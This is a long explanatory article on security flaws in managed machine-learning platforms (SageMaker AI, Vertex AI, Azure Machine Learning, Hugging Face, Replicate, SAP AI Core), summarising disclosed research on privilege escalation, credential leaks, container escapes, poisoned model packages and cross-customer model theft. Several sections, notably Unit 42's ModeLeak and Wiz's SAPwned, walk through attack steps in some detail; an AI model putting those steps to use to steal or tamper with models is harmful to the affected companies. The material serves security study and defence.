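# Privilege escalation and model theft flaws in managed machine-learning platforms

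## How managed training platforms run a customer's code

Amazon SageMaker, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning are cloud services that run a customer's training code or finished model on machines the provider sets up and operates. Companies use these managed machine-learning platforms to train, fine-tune and serve models without keeping their own servers. Since 2021, security researchers have reported flaws in all three. Some flaws let a user with few permissions obtain many more. Others let an attacker copy a customer's models or replace them with altered ones, in some cases from outside the customer's organisation.

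Many of these flaws involve identity. Training code needs permission to read data and save weights, so the platform runs it under an account with those permissions. This is usually not the account of the person who wrote the code.

Two of the three products have changed names. On 3 December 2024, Amazon renamed SageMaker to SageMaker AI and gave the old name to a broader suite of data and analytics tools, according to *What is Amazon SageMaker AI?* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents* (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, 2026) presented Google's successor to Vertex AI on 22 April 2026. Google's documentation now uses Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, or just Agent Platform, in place of Vertex AI. Commands and permissions still use the older names, and most of the security researchers wrote before the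 change at Google.

### Renting a machine and submitting a job

A customer who rents a bare virtual machine gets a computer inside their own cloud account. They choose the operating system, install the libraries, decide whether the machine should have permissions on other resources, and shut it down when they finish. On a managed platform, the customer sends a request instead. For a custom training job on Google Cloud, the request must include one or more worker pools, which specify the machines, and can include settings such as scheduling and environment variables. Google handles the rest. Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models* describes the service as a fully managed, on-demand environment.

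As a middle option, Google also rents out clusters of accelerators that are reserved for a single customer but run by Google. These clusters have login nodes and a scheduler called Slurm. Google's software runs the scheduler and restarts or replaces faulty nodes, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform training clusters overview*.

### One training job from start to finish

Take a team that wants to fine-tune a language model on its company's support tickets.

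Before anything runs, the team uploads the tickets and the code. Both can go into a bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage. A bucket that holds files for the platform to load is called a staging bucket. The team can also package the code as a container image, which holds a program together with its libraries. On AWS, the request for a training job specifies the location of the input data, the image and a location for the output, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*. At this stage the customer owns the storage, the person uploading uses their own account, and the platform has not yet started a machine. Even so, anyone who can write to the bucket can change what the platform will load. The platform's own software also sometimes names the bucket using a formula that strangers can work out. This allows bucket squatting, in which an outsider registers the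 name before the customer does.

Next the platform finds machines. A Google job waits in a queue, usually briefly, but if the customer has run out of quota it waits until more is available, according to Google Cloud's *Understand the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform serverless training service*. The platform then starts virtual machines, fetches the image and runs the container. The provider owns these machines. On Vertex AI they run in a tenant project, a Google-owned project in which the platform runs one customer's jobs and deployed models. *ModeLeak*, a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three tenant projects for a single customer, one each for tuning, custom jobs and deployed models.

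The container now has to read the tickets, which are in the customer's bucket, but it runs on a machine that the customer does not own. To give it access, the platform attaches an identity (an account for software) to the machine. This identity has permissions in the customer project, which is the cloud account, project or subscription that the customer owns and pays for. The job then normally accesses the company's data as this identity, rather than as the data scientist who submitted it.

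When training ends, the code writes the new weights to the output location. This is also in the customer's storage, so the job's identity needs write access to it. AWS's sample policy for a training job allows little beyond listing, reading and writing stored files, fetching container images and writing logs. The first version AWS gives allows reading and writing in every storage bucket, while a second, narrower version limits access to buckets the customer names.

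The team then registers the model. The registry entry belongs to the customer project and links the weights to the container image that will serve them. On AWS, the call for this step takes an image, a path to the weights and, again, an identity.

Deploying a model starts new machines, which also belong to the provider and have their own identity. On Azure, for example, the platform can provision the computers behind an endpoint, the web address that serves predictions. Vertex AI also copies the model into storage that Google controls. Unit 42 found that Google put each deployed model's image into a repository in the tenant project and the model's files into buckets there. Restricting access to the customer's own bucket therefore protects only the original weights, because access to the copy depends on Google's arrangements.

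### Three ways to give a job an identity

The three providers agree that a job needs an identity. They differ over who makes it and who chooses it.

| | Vertex AI | SageMaker AI | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a training job | A service agent, unless the customer names a custom account | The execution role named in the request | The managed identity of the compute cluster, or the submitting user's own identity |
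| Who creates it | Google | The customer, often with a console wizard | The customer, or Azure along with the cluster |
| Who sets its permissions | Google at first; the customer can add more | The customer, often with a policy that AWS wrote | The customer's administrator |
| Identity of a deployed model | Another Google-managed account, or a custom one | The execution role passed when the customer creates the model | The managed identity of the endpoint |

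A service agent is an identity that Google creates and manages so that a service can act on a customer's resources. By default, Google Cloud runs a training container as the project's Custom Code Service Agent. Google creates this account automatically around the time of the first job, and administrators must tick a box to include Google-provided role grants to see it in the console, as Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains. A customer could easily run Vertex AI for months without thinking about the account. The platform's default service agent has access to Cloud Storage and to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and Google gives wanting fewer permissions as a reason to switch to a custom service account.

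A team that switches to a custom account must make Google's service agent an administrator of that account if it also wants the account to serve predictions. Batch predictions still use the service agent for storage and BigQuery, whatever the customer configures. A project can have at most twenty custom accounts per region and service, so a large organisation cannot give each user a separate account.

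On AWS, the customer names an execution role in each request. This is an ordinary AWS role with a trust policy that allows SageMaker to assume it. The console automatically attaches a ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, to new execution roles. AWS calls its permissions "fairly broad". The role can read and write stored files when the bucket or file name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue", and it can list the contents of any bucket. Two teams in one account who both accept the default policy can presumably read each other's SageMaker buckets.

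Azure attaches a managed identity to the compute cluster, so code running there needs no stored password. According to Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services*, the platform uses this identity during a run to connect storage and fetch images, and afterwards the job's own code can use it to reach other resources. If a cluster has several identities, the code picks one. Because the identity belongs to the cluster, everyone who submits jobs there shares it. A job can instead be set to run with the identity of the user who submitted it, and the storage logs then show who read what. If nobody chooses that setting and no storage key is on file, the job uses the cluster's identity.

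Azure customers can also connect storage the older way, with a key or token that the workspace keeps in its vault. Microsoft warns that other workspace users with sufficient permissions can retrieve that credential.

### The metadata service, tokens and scopes

A training job can get credentials without anyone entering a password. It queries the cloud machine's metadata service, a local address that gives code on the machine facts about the machine and its current credentials. AWS describes applications on a virtual machine getting temporary credentials for the attached role this way, and a reading list in a Packt textbook describes the same for Azure's managed identities. On Vertex AI, Unit 42 used the metadata service to get the credentials of the service agent running its test job.

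On Google's and Microsoft's platforms, the code receives an access token, a short-lived credential that lets whoever holds it act as the identity. AWS provides a set of temporary keys that do the same thing. A program that copies a token out of the container can usually use it elsewhere until it expires.

A token can be weaker than the identity behind it. Google's tokens carry scopes, which limit the services a token is good for, so a request succeeds only if it lies in the overlap of two sets:

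*what the request may do = permissions of the identity ∩ scopes of the token*

In *Problems with calling Gemini API from Vertex training job*, a thread on Google's community forum, a user reports that a training job could not call Google's Gemini model. The job's account had the relevant roles, but the call failed with an error about insufficient scopes. This is only one thread, though a second user there had the same trouble with another Google service. Scopes can therefore limit an identity that has too many permissions, provided that whoever sets up the machine, which on a managed platform is the provider, keeps them narrow. Azure has a related limit because code requests a token for a particular service, such as storage. On AWS, the role's policies mostly set the limits.

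The metadata service cannot distinguish the team's training script from other code in the container. A library that the script imports, a tool in the base image and a program hidden in a downloaded model all send their requests from the same place and get the same response. This is the intended behaviour, and Google advises developers to write code that picks up the attached credentials automatically. The arrangement is safer in one respect than the older practice of pasting long-lived keys into scripts, but the identity belongs to the machine, so any code that runs there can normally use it.

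### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file, in a Python format that model developers have used for years, is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. When Python loads the file, a small interpreter follows the instructions, some of which tell it to look up a function and call it with given arguments. The format allows this because some objects can only be rebuilt by calling the function that constructs them, but it doesn't limit the calls to harmless functions. A file that appears to contain only model weights can therefore start a program when it is loaded, before anyone asks the model for a prediction. On a managed platform, that program runs in a container with an identity attached.

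Safer formats such as Safetensors store arrays of numbers with a description of their shapes, and contain no instructions to execute. But a model on these platforms includes more than its weights. When Unit 42 exported a model from Vertex AI, the package included a file naming the container image that would serve it. A container image is a program, so anyone who imports a complete model package from a stranger is importing software.

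### Privilege escalation and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation means gaining permissions one was not granted. The AWS documentation on roles has an example with a user called Alice that also applies to training jobs, with little change.

Alice has permission to start training jobs but not to read the bucket that holds the customer records. Her colleagues' jobs train on those records, so the identity that jobs run under has permission to read the bucket. Alice submits a job whose code copies the records into its output, which she can read. The storage service allows the request because it comes from the job's identity. Alice gets the records without breaking a password or exploiting a bug in the usual sense.

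The training service is a confused deputy, meaning a service with wide permissions that someone induces to use them on behalf of a person who lacks them. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* defines the problem similarly and applies it to one service calling another. In Alice's case, the platform correctly found that she may start jobs, and the storage service correctly found that the job may read the bucket, but neither checked whether Alice herself may read it.

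Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the administrator intended. Microsoft recommends almost exactly this arrangement for private data. The administrator gives the compute cluster's identity access to the storage but gives the data scientists none, so they can reach the data only through training jobs. This is sensible if the aim is to stop people from browsing the records directly, but it does little to stop a data scientist who intends to take them, because the data scientist writes the code that the job runs. To prevent that, the customer would also have to control where a job can send its output.

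### PassRole and actAs

AWS and Google each have a permission that is supposed to control which identities a user can assign to a job. At AWS, a user who names a role in a request must have the PassRole permission for that role. The AWS documentation tells administrators to make sure that nobody can pass a role with more permissions than they should have themselves. If Alice's administrator had followed this advice, Alice could not have chosen a role that reads the records. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* adds that the role must trust the service that receives it and belong to the same AWS account as the user. Seventeen kinds of SageMaker request involve passing a role, including those that create training jobs, models and notebooks.

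In the same article, AWS recommends against letting users pass any role, because this can lead to privilege escalation. Yet the sample notebook policy in the SageMaker documentation lets users pass any role as long as it goes to SageMaker, and AWS's version for customers who want a stricter policy keeps the same permission. Anyone working in a notebook with such a policy can start a job under any role in the account that trusts SageMaker.

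Google's counterpart is a permission called actAs, which a user needs to attach a service account to a resource. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* explains that actAs alone does not let a user create tokens for the account directly, which requires a separate permission. On a training platform this separation provides little protection, because code the user wrote runs with the account attached and can fetch a token.

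Google Cloud lists several services, including App Engine and Dataflow, that used to let people attach certain accounts without the actAs check, and acknowledges that users might have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions" as a result. Those services now make the check, except in some organisations whose existing users would lose access, where the old behaviour continues until an administrator turns it off. Vertex AI is not on the list, but the check applies only when a user attaches an account, and a Vertex AI job with no account specified runs as the service agent. Unit 42 reports that it needed only permission to create custom jobs to get the service agent's access.

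AWS checks the PassRole permission when someone creates a resource with a role or gives it a new one, but it does not check again later, as the security researcher Daniel Grzelak points out in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*. Someone else who can later change the code that the resource runs can therefore use the role without ever having had permission to pass it. Grzelak shows this for SageMaker notebooks. He is not sure that it counts as a vulnerability and leans towards calling it a side effect of the platform's design. He advises treating the right to change start-up code as equal to the right to act as the role. AWS's audit log has no entry for PassRole, because it is a permission that AWS checks during other API calls and not an API call itself. An investigator has to look for the role in the log entry for the request that created or changed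 the resource.

Azure's nearest equivalent seems to be the Managed Identity Operator role, which Microsoft lists among the prerequisites for assigning identities. This requirement applies to the person who sets up the cluster. The identity is already assigned when people later submit jobs there.

### How far the access reaches

"Model theft" on a managed platform can mean three quite different things, depending on which boundary gives way.

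Alice stayed within one customer project. Her employer owned the records, the bucket and the permissions that let her job read them. Such access can still be serious, since a large company may rely on permissions alone to separate hundreds of people and several confidential projects. The company can reduce the risk by giving jobs identities with fewer permissions.

Cross-deployment access lets one deployed model reach the same customer's other models. Unit 42 demonstrated this in its own test environment, where a deployed poisoned model could copy the project's other deployed models and their adapters (small sets of extra weights produced by fine-tuning). The boundary that failed was inside Google's tenant project, so the customer could avoid deploying the poisoned model or give it a custom account, but could not repair the isolation between deployments. Google has since fixed the specific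 flaws.

In cross-customer access, an attacker reaches the data or models of an unrelated customer, with or without an environment of their own on the platform. An entry of 20 February 2026 in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs, that could have let an attacker with no credentials use bucket squatting to run code in other customers' environments and steal or poison their models. The bulletin's term for this is "cross-tenant", which is easy to confuse with "tenant project", a project that serves only one customer. A company's own permissions offer limited protection because the attacker doesn't need them. The victim's software delivers the files to a bucket that the attacker already owns.

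## First findings, 2021 to mid-2024: exposed keys and access to other customers

The earliest reports concerned notebooks, not training jobs. A notebook is a document in which a data scientist writes code, runs it piece by piece and sees the results, usually in a browser. The machine that runs a notebook, like a training machine, has an identity that any code running there can use.

### SageMaker notebooks and their shared web domain

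In December 2021 Gafnit Amiga of Lightspin, a cloud security company, reported that the owner of a SageMaker notebook could run code in another AWS customer's notebook. The victim had to be logged in to AWS, follow a link and click once more on the page that opened. Security Boulevard's republished copy of Amiga's report, *AWS SageMaker Jupyter Notebook Instance Takeover* (2021), traces the problem to cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser.

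AWS gave each notebook its own web address under the same parent domain. Browsers mostly keep pages from different addresses apart, but they let a page set a cookie for the parent domain and then send that cookie to every address under it. Amiga could control one such address by renting a notebook, because a notebook's owner can edit the web page it serves.

This mattered because JupyterLab, the program that runs the notebooks, relied on a cookie to detect forged requests. A malicious page can try to send commands to a site where the user is already logged in, and the browser may attach the user's login cookies. JupyterLab therefore stored a random value in a cookie and required each command to repeat it. This protection depended on pages from other sites being unable to obtain the value, but Amiga's page had set the cookie itself and could repeat its value. JupyterLab also didn't check the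 Origin header, which identifies the site a request came from.

As another defence, Chrome normally withholds login cookies when a different site sends this kind of request. At the time it made an exception for cookies less than two minutes old, and the attacking page could prompt AWS to issue new ones.

Amiga used forged requests to install an extension in the victim's notebook. The machines themselves were properly separated, but the requests reached the notebook through the victim's browser. The extension opened a terminal and fetched the execution role's credentials from the metadata service. If the role had AWS's ready-made SageMaker policy, an attacker could then read stored files and create network endpoints, among other things. AWS fixed the flaw by checking the Origin header, and Lightspin announced the finding after the fix. Amiga mentions no change to the shared domain.

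### Storage keys in Azure's log files

Nitesh Surana, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, asked what someone could find after getting into an Azure Machine Learning compute instance, a ready-made Linux machine that Microsoft manages and customers use for development. Every compute instance in a workspace connects to the same file share, which holds the team's notebooks and scripts. Connecting required the storage account's name and its access key, a long-lived password for the whole account. The share did not accept managed identities, so Microsoft's software had to deliver the key to each machine.

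In *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service*, Surana describes finding the key in plain text in an error log and in the system's log of administrator commands. Microsoft fixed both exposures. While checking the fixes, Surana found the key again in the configuration files of two Microsoft programs on the machine.

A fifth leak exposed the access token of a compute instance's owner. When a user closed a terminal in the browser, Azure sent the token to the instance in a web address, which the instance's web server logged. These tokens lasted about 90 minutes on average and worked from outside Azure.

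In a shared workspace, a user who reads a log on a machine they already use can gain access to much more than that machine. Azure deliberately lets any user of a workspace edit the others' notebooks, and the storage account that the key opens can also hold the team's datasets and models. Surana concludes that customers should treat the entire workspace as compromised if an attacker gets hold of one user, one compute instance or the file share. Users may also share their logs with other people. On GitHub, Surana found a support request for an older Azure service in which someone asked a user to share logs from the same folder that had contained the key.

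Surana reported the leaks to Microsoft through the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting flaws to software makers. Surana reported one of them on 4 October 2022 and Microsoft fixed it on 31 October, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023).

Microsoft grouped the leaks under one number, CVE-2023-23382, in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2023-23382 Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance Information Disclosure Vulnerability* rates them "Important", with a score of 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needed to be logged in and able to read the logs, but did not need administrator rights. Surana adds that reading the administrator log did require those rights, but the default user on a compute instance can assume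 them. After the fix, Surana checked again and found neither the key nor the token on the machine.

It is less clear what customers had to do. The advisory, dated 14 February 2023, states that the flaw "requires customer action to resolve" and explains how to check whether a compute instance runs the fixed version, 3.0.02076.0001. In August a Microsoft spokesperson told TechTarget that "no customer action is needed" (*Trend Micro discloses 'silent threat' flaws in Azure ML*, 2023). Later that month Microsoft corrected some links in the advisory but left the notice about customer action in place. A customer with an old compute instance who believed the spokesperson could have kept running it with the key in its logs.

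### The agent that Microsoft installs

In the second article of the series, Surana reports that one of the two programs with the key in its configuration also accepted requests over the network without credentials. The program is an agent, a background program for managing the machine, that Microsoft installs on every compute instance, where it keeps the file share connected. It runs with full administrator rights, and its source code is not public.

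A caller could list the programs running on the compute instance and read their logs. JupyterLab's log included commands that users had run with administrator rights, so a password typed in such a command would appear there. Surana named the flaw MLSee because an attacker could watch what a data scientist was doing.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker needed access to a machine in the same subnet of the customer's private network. This was a real obstacle, but Microsoft advised customers to put compute instances on a private network for safety. An attacker who controlled any other machine in that subnet, such as an old web server that nobody had updated, could then read the logs. Azure's own logging did not record this access. The customer had not installed the agent and did not own the machine it ran on.

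The flaw is CVE-2023-28312. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2023-28312 Azure Machine Learning Information Disclosure Vulnerability* again gives a score of 6.5, lists version 3.0.02199.0001, dated 11 April 2023, as the fix, and says that customers must act. Under the same CVE, Zero Day Initiative lists a local variant that required an attacker to run code on the compute instance, but with few privileges. Since the fix, only a proxy on the machine can reach the agent.

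### Identity tokens that worked outside Azure

Only the machine a managed identity belongs to should be able to request its tokens. In *You Can't See Me*, Surana and Fiser show that this restriction did not hold on compute instances.

Each compute instance held a certificate and matching private key, which Microsoft's agents used to prove to a central service which machine they were on. The service was reachable from the internet. When Surana and Fiser copied the certificate and key to a machine outside Azure and asked for a token, the service refused. But the agent that connects the file share used the same certificate with a different part of the service, which accepted requests from anywhere. That part issued tokens for the managed identity and returned the storage account's key in encrypted form. The means to decrypt the key were also on the compute instance.

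The attacker first needed to run code with high privileges on the compute instance, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance certificate Exposure of Resource* (2023). Such an attacker can already get tokens on the machine itself, which may be why Microsoft considered the bug low severity. But the certificate was valid for two years, so an attacker who copied it once could keep fetching tokens after losing access to the machine. Replacing the storage key, the usual response to a leak, did not help, because the attacker could use the certificate to fetch the new key. Surana and Fiser found no documented way to replace the certificate short of deleting the compute instance.

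A customer would have struggled to notice a request from outside Azure, because its sign-in record differed from that of a normal request only in the identifiers. Neither record included a network address.

The Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw on 7 April 2023. On 20 July Microsoft promised a fix within 30 to 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative published a short advisory, ZDI-23-1056, on 9 August, before there was a fix. At Microsoft's request, the researchers left the details out of that month's talk at Black Hat USA, a security conference. Microsoft later confirmed that it had patched the flaw as of January 2024, about nine months after the report, and the certificate no longer works outside the compute instance. Surana and Fiser give no CVE number for it.

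An earlier, similar case involved Azure Functions, a service for running small programs. In their Black Hat Asia 2024 talk, *Breaking Managed Identity Barriers in Azure Services*, Fiser and Surana describe obtaining tokens from the service in April 2022 that worked outside Azure. They say a fix was still in progress in September 2023.

### Storage as a way in

The storage account kept turning up in this research because so much depends on it. Surana and Fiser connect it to a well-known leak, in which Microsoft's own AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of data through a sharing link that granted too much. The link also allowed people to change files, models included. From the name of the account they infer that it probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace, since Azure names these accounts after the workspace and adds ten random digits. (The digits are a useful precaution: Aqua,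 another cloud security company, later found AWS services whose storage names outsiders could predict.)

*Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the security-testing company NetSPI, reports that a person who can write to such an account's file share can insert code into a notebook without having any permissions in Azure Machine Learning. The code runs when the owner next runs the notebook, or automatically if the notebook is on a schedule. NetSPI also found that users with the Reader role, which should only let them look at a workspace, could obtain the storage key and gain write access. Microsoft fixed this second problem promptly, but people with write access to the workspace can still retrieve the credentials, and notebooks remained linked to storage. In 2025 the security company Orca showed that someone with the same kind of storage access could also run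 code in Azure's training pipelines, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reported.

Surana told TechTarget that Microsoft had closed several of Trend Micro's other reports as "by design", with clear explanations. For the flaws it did fix, the researchers had trouble finding out how and when.

### Hugging Face and Replicate: uploaded models that ran code

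None of the Azure flaws gave an attacker another company's data. In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security software company, looked for flaws that would, and published reports on three AI services between April and July. The researchers signed up for each service as customers and ran their own code, which the services allowed. The first two reports concern inference, the use of a finished model to make predictions.

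Hugging Face hosts a large public library of models and lets visitors try them on its machines. In a post that SC Magazine's *Private AI models, customer data at risk to cross-tenant attacks* dates to 4 April, Wiz describes uploading a copy of the language model GPT-2 with a pickle file that ran the researchers' code. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and labelled dangerous ones, but still ran them. The code ran in a container managed by Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over a group of machines called a cluster. From there Wiz could query the underlying machine's metadata service, take on that machine's identity and read secrets in the cluster. In Spaces, a separate service for hosting applications, Wiz could also read and overwrite container images in a registry that several customers shared. Wiz infers that it could have reached other customers' private models, but does not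 describe opening any. Hugging Face says it has resolved the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems. It continues to accept pickle files because so many people use them. By then it was also using Wiz's products, which may have influenced the two companies' praise of each other.

Replicate, a smaller service for running models, takes each model as a container image. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the researchers' container shared a network connection with one of Replicate's own containers. That second container had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue that held requests from many customers. Wiz had no password for the queue, but could insert commands into the connection because it was already logged in. To avoid touching anyone else's data, the researchers intercepted a request from a second account of their own.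 They received the prompt and the answer, and could change the answer. Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024, and The Hacker News (2024) covered it in May. According to a summary of *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post by Replicate's Nick Stenning, Replicate fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours by encrypting its internal traffic and removing certain network privileges from model containers. Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

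### SAP AI Core: from a training job to the whole cluster

The third report, Wiz's *SAPwned*, is the most closely related to managed training. It covers AI Core, a service from the German business software company SAP for training and running models. Customers often connect AI Core to their other systems, so it stores credentials for their accounts at AWS, Azure and SAP's own HANA database. The researchers started with a customer account that had basic permissions and submitted an ordinary job. SAP's cluster ran the job in a container, as the service was designed to do.

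SAP had restricted the container in two ways. A checking program rejected jobs with dangerous settings, such as administrator rights. A proxy program running alongside each job filtered the job's network traffic so that users could not explore SAP's internal network.

The checking program missed two settings. One let the job see into the proxy's processes, where Wiz found a token for the server that configures all such proxies. The other let the job choose the user ID it ran under, and Wiz chose the proxy's. The filter exempted traffic from that ID, because otherwise the proxy would have had to filter its own traffic, so the job's traffic also went unfiltered.

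Beyond the filter were services that required no login at all. They accepted requests from anyone on the internal network.

| Internal service | What it allowed without a login | What Wiz obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Loki, a store for logs | Reading its configuration | AWS credentials for a bucket of logs from SAP's services and customers' jobs |
| Six shared file systems | Reading and editing files | Code and training data, in folders by customer number |
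| Tiller, which installs software on a cluster | Reading its records | Credentials to read and change SAP's internal container images and build files |
| Tiller | Installing a package | Administrator rights over the cluster |

At least two of these flaws came from default settings. By default, Tiller does not require a login, and according to Wiz, neither do the file systems. Either default is tolerable on a network where every program belongs to the operator, but SAP's network also ran customers' programs.

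With administrator rights over the cluster, an attacker could have entered other customers' containers, copied their models and training data, or altered their models' results. The attacker could also have read customers' stored credentials. Wiz demonstrated this on its own account by retrieving, in plain text, the keys to its AWS storage, SAP HANA account and container images. In its summary, Wiz says more broadly that it gained access to "customers' cloud credentials", and the same permissions do seem to have applied to every customer's credentials. The shared file systems provide more direct evidence of cross-customer access, because the researchers listed other customers' folders there. Wiz says that no customer data was compromised. Another key gave read and write access to SAP's images on Google's registry, so an attacker might have been able to plant code in software that SAP would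 later run.

Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024. On 16 February SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed secrets. Twelve days later Wiz reported bypassing the fix with two new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the fix was too narrow. SAP deployed fixes for all the reported vulnerabilities on 15 May, and Wiz published its findings on 17 July. Wiz did not say in its report how SAP changed the internal services or whether they now require a login. Customers could have done little to protect themselves beyond storing credentials with fewer permissions.

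### A customer's model as an untrusted program

Wiz presents the three cases as a weakness of AI services in particular. In *SAP security holes raise questions about the rush to AI*, Forrester analyst Jeff Pollard accepted that the SAP findings were "real and correct" but attributed them mostly to badly configured infrastructure, which could endanger data in any cloud service. He has a point, since open file systems and unprotected installers were familiar problems long before companies sold model training as a service. Wiz itself says that securing the internal services could have reduced the takeover to a minor incident.

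But an attacker normally has to break in before finding such things, whereas a training service gives that initial access to anyone with an account. An inference service does much the same if it accepts pickle files or containers. This is the strongest part of Wiz's argument. A provider has to treat a customer's model or training script as an unknown program already inside its network, so it cannot let internal services trust a request because it comes from inside the network. Hugging Face's decision to keep pickle but separate the machines that load it follows this reasoning.

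Later work suggests that containers alone do not separate customers well enough. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, describe CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to its processors. The flaw let anyone who controlled a container image reach the files of the underlying machine. At Replicate, the two Wiz researchers used it to find the password to the same central queue. At DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, they used it to find customers' secrets and credentials for a large cluster. NVIDIA has since fixed the flaw, and the researchers recommend adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

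Surana tested Azure's training jobs in 2023. Their containers were weak because they ran with elevated privileges, and *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats* reports an escape from one to the underlying virtual machine. That machine was in Microsoft's subscription, and no other customer shared it. The only other machines within reach were running Surana's own jobs. Jobs belonging to the same customer were less strictly separated. Surana had a job leave a file on the underlying machine, deleted the job and started a new one in the same workspace. Sometimes the file was still there, because Azure had reused the machine.

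## Vertex AI in 2024: from one permission to every deployed model

Google gives each Vertex AI customer its own tenant projects, so an attacker who gets into one should find only that customer's material. ModeLeak, which Unit 42 published in November 2024, describes two ways to reach much of that material. In the first, a user who could only start training jobs gained access to the storage and data tables of a whole customer project. In the second, an attacker could use a poisoned model to copy every other model the customer had deployed.

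The Hacker News reports that Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty did the research. Montalbano's *Google AI Platform Bugs Leak Proprietary Enterprise LLMs* dates the publication to 12 November, but at least some of the testing seems to have been done about a year earlier, because one of the screenshots shows a model evaluation from 8 December 2023.

### A training job with access to all the data

A user needs the aiplatform.customJobs.create permission to start a custom job. In Unit 42's test, this permission alone was enough to reach data tables, though it sounds like permission to use machines. An administrator might give it to a contractor to test training code, without realizing that it could also expose sales tables the contractor isn't supposed to access.

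The researchers did not have to break into anything, because a custom job runs whatever code the user supplies. They submitted a container image that let them work on the machine interactively once the job had started. The machine was in a tenant project, and the job ran as the Custom Code Service Agent, the identity that Google creates for training code. With this agent's credentials, the researchers could do the following in the customer project:

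- create, delete, read and write all storage buckets
- access all BigQuery tables
- list all service accounts

Unit 42's list of the agent's permissions also includes the right to request access tokens for service accounts. An identity with that right across a project can act as other service accounts there, some of which may have permissions it lacks. The agent's reach may therefore have been wider than storage and BigQuery, though Unit 42 does not report trying this.

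Access to every bucket is already serious for a company that trains models, because training data and finished weights are usually stored in buckets. The agent could both read and write, so an attacker could have copied a model's weights or replaced them with altered ones before deployment. The researchers describe reading and exporting data but not replacing a model, although the permissions they list would have allowed it.

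Google's actAs check did not prevent this, because it applies only when a user names an account. If the account field is blank, a custom job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, according to a copy of Google's definition on Rust Digger, a site about software written in Rust. A user who left the field blank therefore got the agent's access to every bucket without the check that naming even an account with few permissions would have triggered.

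Many users probably have the permission to create jobs, because the platform's ready-made administrator and editor roles both include it, according to Google Cloud's documentation. On the same page, Google recommends that customers write their own, narrower roles.

### Google's internal images

The training job also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own software. Unit 42 could read the script that sets up a training machine when Google starts it, and found details of internal Google repositories that store container images. The researchers then downloaded images that their original account had no permission to fetch.

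Unit 42 does not name the images or describe their contents. It also says it could not work out how far this access went, because Google grants permissions for a whole repository at a time. The images were presumably parts of the platform itself, so they could help an attacker look for further flaws. Unit 42 reports only downloading images, but a few months earlier Wiz had found something worse at SAP, a key that could change the provider's images as well as read them.

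### A poisoned model in the tenant project

The second flaw did not depend on the first, although Montalbano describes the poisoned model as a next step after the custom job. In Unit 42's account, an attacker needs no permissions in the customer project but does need someone at the company to deploy the poisoned model. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker uploads the model to a public repository, and a data scientist imports it into Vertex AI and deploys it. The researchers performed both roles themselves in a test environment they had set up.

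The researchers trained a harmless model on Vertex AI and exported it. In the exported package, they replaced the name of the serving image with the name of their own image, then imported the package and deployed it. Vertex AI started their image, which gave them access to the running container.

The attack did not require changing the weights, so a scan of the weight files would have found nothing wrong. But someone who downloads only a public model's weights and serves them with a trusted image would not be exposed to this version of the attack. A pickle file with a hidden program could presumably get an attacker into the same kind of container, but the researchers did not test that.

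The container ran under custom-online-prediction, an account that Google manages in the tenant project. According to Google Cloud's current documentation, the default account for such containers can read the model's files, and developers should not rely on it for anything else. Customers cannot change the account's permissions. In the test, the account could read far more than one model's files.

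### How read-only access was enough

The researchers first had to find out what the account could do. It could not read the tenant project's access policy, which would have listed its permissions, but it could query Google about individual permissions. The researchers compiled a list from the answers, and every permission on it was read-only.

Next they listed the resources in the tenant project and found three Kubernetes clusters, which ran the deployed models. Their own model was in the third cluster, which was new.

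Kubernetes has its own accounts and permissions, separate from those of Google Cloud. Google had linked the two systems, so that an account in one corresponded to accounts in the other. The prediction account could therefore fetch the credentials for a cluster and use them to see what was inside. The researchers tried and failed to create, change or delete things there and to run commands in other containers, but they could list the containers.

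That list included the address of each container's image. At first the researchers saw two images, both from their own deployments of the poisoned model. Google had stored each image in a separate repository. This would have isolated the deployments if each had its own account, but the prediction account could read both repositories.

The name in the list was not enough to download an image, so the researchers looked up each image's digest, a fingerprint that identifies one exact version. The account was not allowed to start new containers, which ruled out the most obvious way of fetching an image. But its access token worked outside the container, so they used it to copy the images to another machine.

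The researchers then searched the other two clusters, where the same account was also valid, and found two serving images in the first cluster and one in the second. These came from models that other teams had deployed in the same customer project, and the researchers could download them in the same way. Unit 42 says it had access to the images of all deployed models in the project.

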